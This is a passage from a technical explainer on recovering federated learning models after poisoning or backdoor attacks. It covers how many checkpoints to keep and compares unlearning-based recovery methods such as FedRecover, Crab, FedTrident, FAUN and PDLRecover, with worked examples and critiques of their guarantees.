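Suppose the server saves a checkpoint every ten rounds. An attacker plants a backdoor in round 143, and the developers discover it just after the server saves the checkpoint from round 180. The checkpoints from rounds 150, 160, 170 and 180 all contain the backdoor, so the newest clean one is from round 140. The server restores it and repeats the next forty rounds without the attacker. These include rounds 141 and 142, which were clean but came after the restored checkpoint.

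If the server had kept only its last three checkpoints, from rounds 160, 170 and 180, it would have no clean copy and would have to repeat all 180 rounds. Keeping the last five would have preserved a clean copy.

In the example, the developers know when the poison entered. Cao and colleagues point out that the server usually doesn't, so it may not be able to simply roll back. If the trigger is known, developers can narrow down the round by testing the saved models. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Aupy, Benoit and colleagues study hardware errors that go unnoticed for a while and suggest a binary search, which tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change. With 18 checkpoints, this takes at most five tests. But the search is reliable only if every model after the poisoned round fails the test. Backdoors can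 fade and return, so it's worth testing a few older copies too.

### How many checkpoints to keep, and how far apart

Let s be the number of rounds between checkpoints, k the number of checkpoints the server keeps, and d the number of rounds from the poisoned one to the discovery, counting both ends. The server is certain to have a clean copy if:

(k − 1) × s ≥ d

In the example, d is 38 and s is 10, so k must be at least 5. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) gives a special case for hardware errors, in which two copies are enough if the detection delay is no longer than the time between checkpoints.

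On average, the server repeats about d + s/2 rounds. Doubling the spacing s from 10 to 20 rounds adds only about five repeated rounds and lets the same number of checkpoints cover twice as much history. When storage is limited, it is better to space checkpoints further apart than to keep a short history.

The delay is rarely known in advance. Aupy and colleagues model it with an exponential distribution, in which long delays become steadily less likely. If the average delay is m rounds, the chance that an attack leaves the server without a clean copy is at most:

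e^(−(k − 1) × s / m)

If detection delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 rounds, and a checkpoint is saved every ten rounds, the chance that every saved copy is poisoned is 37% with three copies, 14% with five and 0.7% with eleven. To keep this risk below 1%, the saved copies have to span about 4.6 times the average delay, or 92 rounds here. Eleven copies ten rounds apart or six copies twenty rounds apart would be enough. The real risk may be higher, because some backdoors stay hidden far longer than an exponential distribution would suggest.

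Saving checkpoints more often can increase the risk of having no clean copy left. In one of Aupy and colleagues' scenarios, a large computer has an error about every nine hours, takes ten minutes to save a checkpoint and keeps three. The most efficient interval between saves is around 100 minutes, and the risk of running out of clean copies during a ten-day job is 1 in 2,617. If saving and recovery both become ten times faster, the most efficient interval drops below 35 minutes. The three copies then cover so little time that the risk rises to 1 in 2.

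The checkpoints don't have to be evenly spaced. Aupy and colleagues mention keeping some older copies as future work. For instance, the server could keep its last three checkpoints plus one from every fiftieth round. After round 180, it would have copies from rounds 50, 100, 150, 160, 170 and 180. It would have to go back to round 100 and repeat 80 rounds instead of 40, but it could recover from any poisoning after round 50 without starting over. At a minimum, the history should reach back to the last model that passed the developers' most thorough tests.

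### Four ways to recover

Checkpoints help less if the attackers took part from the beginning, because then only the initial model is completely clean. Researchers have proposed several ways to recover in that case. Many come from work on unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data or clients from a trained model.

| Approach | Starting point | What the server must have stored | Main weakness |
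|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the attackers | initial model | nothing | repeats the whole run |
| Replay stored updates (FedEraser, FedRecover) | initial model | individual updates from many or all rounds | storage, and errors in the reconstruction |
| Return to a less affected model (Crab) | an early stored model | selected models and individual updates | some poison may remain |
| Subtract the attackers' contribution (FedTrident, FAUN) | poisoned model | a running total per client, or the attackers' recent updates | honest clients' later updates also reflect the attack |

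*Federated Unlearning* (2020) introduced FedEraser, the older of the two replay methods. The server stores clients' updates during training. To recover, it restarts from the initial model and collects new updates from the remaining clients. It keeps the direction of each new update but rescales it to the length of the stored one. If a client's stored update was (3, 4), which has length 5, and its new update is (0, 2), the server uses (0, 5). The stored length sets the size of each step, so the clients can do less training.

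In FedRecover, the server estimates most of the new updates itself. With a single parameter, the estimate is:

new update ≈ old update + h × (recovered parameter − old parameter)

Here h is the curvature of the client's loss, and an update is the slope of that loss. Suppose the old update was 0.30 at a parameter value of 2.0. If the recovered model is at 1.8 and h is 0.5, the estimate is 0.20. For a full model, the server approximates the curvature from recent changes in the parameters and updates. Errors in the estimates build up, so the clients compute exact updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks suspiciously large.

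In one test by Cao and colleagues, 40 malicious clients gave a digit classifier a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average.

Storing each client's updates takes much more space than storing only the combined models. If a model takes up 10 megabytes and 100 clients train in each of 1,000 rounds, the individual updates take up 1,000 gigabytes, compared with 10 gigabytes for the combined models.

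### What Crab stores and where it rolls back to

Crab comes closest to an ordinary rollback. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed it to store less than FedRecover and to avoid rolling back all the way to the initial model.

During training, the server divides the rounds into windows. A window ends when the loss has fallen by 10% since it began, so a fall from 2.30 to 0.46 gives about 15 windows. Within each window, the server uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed from one round to the next, and keeps the 60% of rounds with the largest changes. For each of these rounds, it keeps the updates of the 70% of clients whose updates point most nearly in the same direction as the combined update. It therefore stores 42% of all client updates.

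Once a detection method has identified the attackers, the server scores each stored model by its sensitivity to them:

1. For each stored round, it calculates the clients' influence, which is the weighted sum of the differences between their updates and the combined update of the previous stored round.
2. It repeats the calculation without the attackers. The distance between the two results is the attackers' effect on that round.
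3. It adds up these effects from the first stored round to the model in question.
4. It compares the total with β times the honest clients' accumulated influence. Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.3.
5. It restores the latest stored model whose total is within that limit.

(The printed limit is a list of numbers, which cannot be compared with a single score, so the server presumably uses its length.) Here is an example with invented values:

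| Stored round | Attackers' total effect | Honest clients' total influence | Limit (β = 0.3) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.08 | yes |
| 7 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 1.44 | yes |
| 11 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1.68 | no |
| 14 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.86 | no |

The server restores the model from round 7. The honest clients then train from it, and the server combines the directions of their new updates with the lengths of the stored ones, as in FedEraser. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes a related method, SIFU, which also returns to the most recent model with limited sensitivity to the removed clients.

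One of the score's two weaknesses is that an attacker's updates may be missing from storage because they differ from everyone else's. Suppose five honest clients propose 0.10 and an attacker proposes −0.30. The average is 0.03 instead of 0.10, so the attacker has cancelled two thirds of the round's progress. But the attacker's update points the opposite way from the average, so the server doesn't store it and gives it a sensitivity of zero. Jiang and colleagues take a zero to mean the attacker had a negligible effect, which is wrong here.

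The score also measures how much the attackers contributed, not whether the damage lasted. In the run poisoned in round 143, if every honest round adds 1 to the honest total and the attack adds 10 to the attackers' total, the limit is about 43 and the poisoned model passes easily. Crab would then restore the newest stored model, which contains the backdoor. For a single late attack, an ordinary checkpoint from before the attacker's first round is safer.

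### Crab's bound and its results

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery "certified" because they prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model and a retrained one:

distance ≤ √(η × [(F₀ − F\*) × (r + τ) + ½ × L × η² × G² × (r × Σσ² + τ)])

η is the learning rate, F₀ is the loss of the restored model and F\* is the lowest possible loss. Crab runs for r rounds and retraining for τ. L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, G limits the size of the updates, and the σ values reflect how much the server rescales them in each round. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that the clients' updates are limited in size and correct on average.

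This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The proof adds up how far each model can move from the starting point, so the bound grows with the number of rounds and does not show that the two models end up close together. More importantly, the "retrained" model in the proof also starts from the checkpoint that Crab restored. If that checkpoint contains a backdoor, both models start with it, and the bound does not show whether training removes it.

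Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with 20 clients for 40 rounds, with 10%, 25% or 50% of the clients malicious. Crab went back to rounds 5 to 7 when there were few attackers and to rounds 2 or 3 when half the clients were malicious, so the rollback saved at most seven rounds. Replaying only the stored 60% of rounds saved more, cutting 40 rounds to 24 even without the rollback.

With half the clients planting a backdoor, accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell to around 10%, which is no better than chance because a tenth of the images belonged to the target class. A recovery round took 0.68 seconds instead of 1.47 on the digits, but 11.6 instead of 12.1 on small colour photographs, so the time saved per round fell from about 54% to 4% on the harder task.

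Raising the threshold β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5%. At 0.9, accuracy fluctuated and dropped noticeably because the server was restoring models that already contained the attack.

### Subtracting the attackers' updates

The fastest methods keep the poisoned model and try to remove the attackers' contribution. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a 2022 method that subtracts a client's accumulated updates, then repairs the model by training it to imitate another model's outputs (distillation).

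*FedTrident* does something similar during training. The server keeps a running total of each client's accepted updates. When it expels a client, it divides that client's total by the typical number of accepted updates per round and subtracts the result from the model. In the earlier example with six clients, the attacker's −6.50 contributed −1.08 to the average of −1.00. Subtracting that contribution gives 0.08, slightly below the honest clients' average of 0.10 because the server still divides by six instead of five.

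That error is small, but the method also doesn't account for how the attack changed everyone else's updates, so the correction works best soon after the attack. If honest training has already brought the parameter back from −1.00 to 0.10 by the time the server expels the attacker, subtracting −1.08 pushes it up to 1.18.

FedTrident was built for cars that learn to classify road conditions from photographs. In simulations, 30 of 100 cars relabelled dangerous roads as safer ones. Subtracting the expelled cars' updates raised the share of correctly recognised dangerous roads by an average of 4.8 percentage points over filtering and expulsion alone. FedTrident also has an optional rollback check that discards a round if the model gets worse at recognising the attacked class. As printed, the algorithm then compares the next round with the discarded round's scores, so it has the same flaw as comparing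 with the previous round's loss.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose a method called FAUN that stores only the attackers' most recent updates, ten per attacker in the main tests. The server averages them and uses a small clean dataset to find the nearby update that would do the most damage. It removes this exaggerated version of the attack from the model for ten rounds while honest clients train, then continues with ordinary training. (The printed formula moves the model in the same direction as the attackers' updates did, which is probably a sign error.)

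Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The original training took 200 rounds.

| Method | Accuracy after an untargeted attack | Time | Accuracy after a backdoor attack | Backdoor success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 s | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 s | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 490 s | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490 s |
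| Crab | 93.6% | 376 s | 93.7% | 0.8% | 338 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 s | 90.4% | 0.5% | 744 s |

FedRecover and FedEraser were slower and less accurate than retraining. FedRecover is meant to reduce the work clients do, which matters more on phones than in a simulation, but these results are a good reason to try plain retraining first when the model is small. Crab may have done worse here than it normally would, since Zhao and colleagues write that all three rival methods started from scratch, and Crab normally doesn't.

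FAUN looks best, but the test suited it because the attackers behaved consistently. If an attacker poisoned round 143 and then trained honestly, its last ten updates would all be honest. The server would exaggerate and remove those, and the backdoor might survive.

Ordinary rollback compares well with FAUN when a clean checkpoint exists. Going back from round 180 to round 140 means repeating 40 rounds, or 22% of the run, while FAUN needed 50 rounds after a run of 200, or 25%. Rollback also removes the poison completely, because the restored model never contained it.

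### Identified attackers and visible updates

Unlike a loss check, all four approaches require knowing which clients to leave out. FPP's reputation scores can't identify an attacker whose backdoor passes the check. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover still matched retraining when the detection method made some mistakes. But retraining with the same mistakes includes the same undetected attackers, so matching it doesn't prove the model is clean.

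Some unlearning methods also need the removed client's help. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), which has the same main title as the earlier FedEraser paper, the client that wants to be forgotten first reverses its own training. This suits someone withdrawing their data but doesn't help against an attacker.

The other obstacle is secure aggregation, which prevents the server from storing the individual updates that FedEraser, FedRecover and Crab need, FedTrident's running totals, or FAUN's recent updates. The server can still store combined models and lists of participants, exclude suspected clients, and retrain from a clean checkpoint. If the attackers were there from the first round, it has to retrain from the start.

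### PDLRecover's attempt to keep updates private

In *PDLRecover*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to make a replay like FedRecover's possible without revealing anyone's updates. Their system has no server. Each client uses Shamir's secret sharing to split its update into shares and gives one to every other client.

Suppose two clients hide the values 3 and 5 in the lines 3 + 2x and 5 + 4x. One helper receives both lines' values at x = 1 and adds them to get 5 + 9 = 14. A second helper does the same at x = 2 and gets 7 + 13 = 20. The line through these two totals is 8 + 6x, so its value at x = 0 is 8, the sum of the hidden values. Neither helper can work out the 3 or the 5 alone, although the two could do so together. With more clients, the system can require more of them to collude to uncover a value. Once the attackers are identified, the helpers add only the honest clients' shares.

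The researchers tested this with 200 clients, up to 60 of them malicious, on two image datasets and a set of movement recordings from phones. Recovered models reached about 91% to 92% accuracy in about a third less time than retraining, which reached 93% to 94%. Only about 82 of the 1,000 rounds required exact updates, but the clients also had to do the estimation that FedRecover leaves to the server. The attack was a backdoor, yet Li and colleagues report only accuracy, not how often the trigger still worked.

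The proof also doesn't show that the curvature estimate calculated from shares equals the one clients would get from the real updates. It simply defines the combined estimate as the sum of what the clients calculate from their shares. Adding shares gives the right answer for sums, but the curvature estimate multiplies and divides stored updates by one another. If 8 is split into shares of 3 and 5, for example, the squares of the shares don't add up to 8². A separate bound on the distance from a retrained model assumes that the estimation error is limited, that all the attackers have been identified, and that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl), which is not true of neural networks.

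Storage would be a problem too, because each client has to keep a share from every other client for every round. With 200 clients, 1,000 rounds and updates of 100 megabytes, roughly the size of the network in the image tests, each device would need about 20 terabytes.
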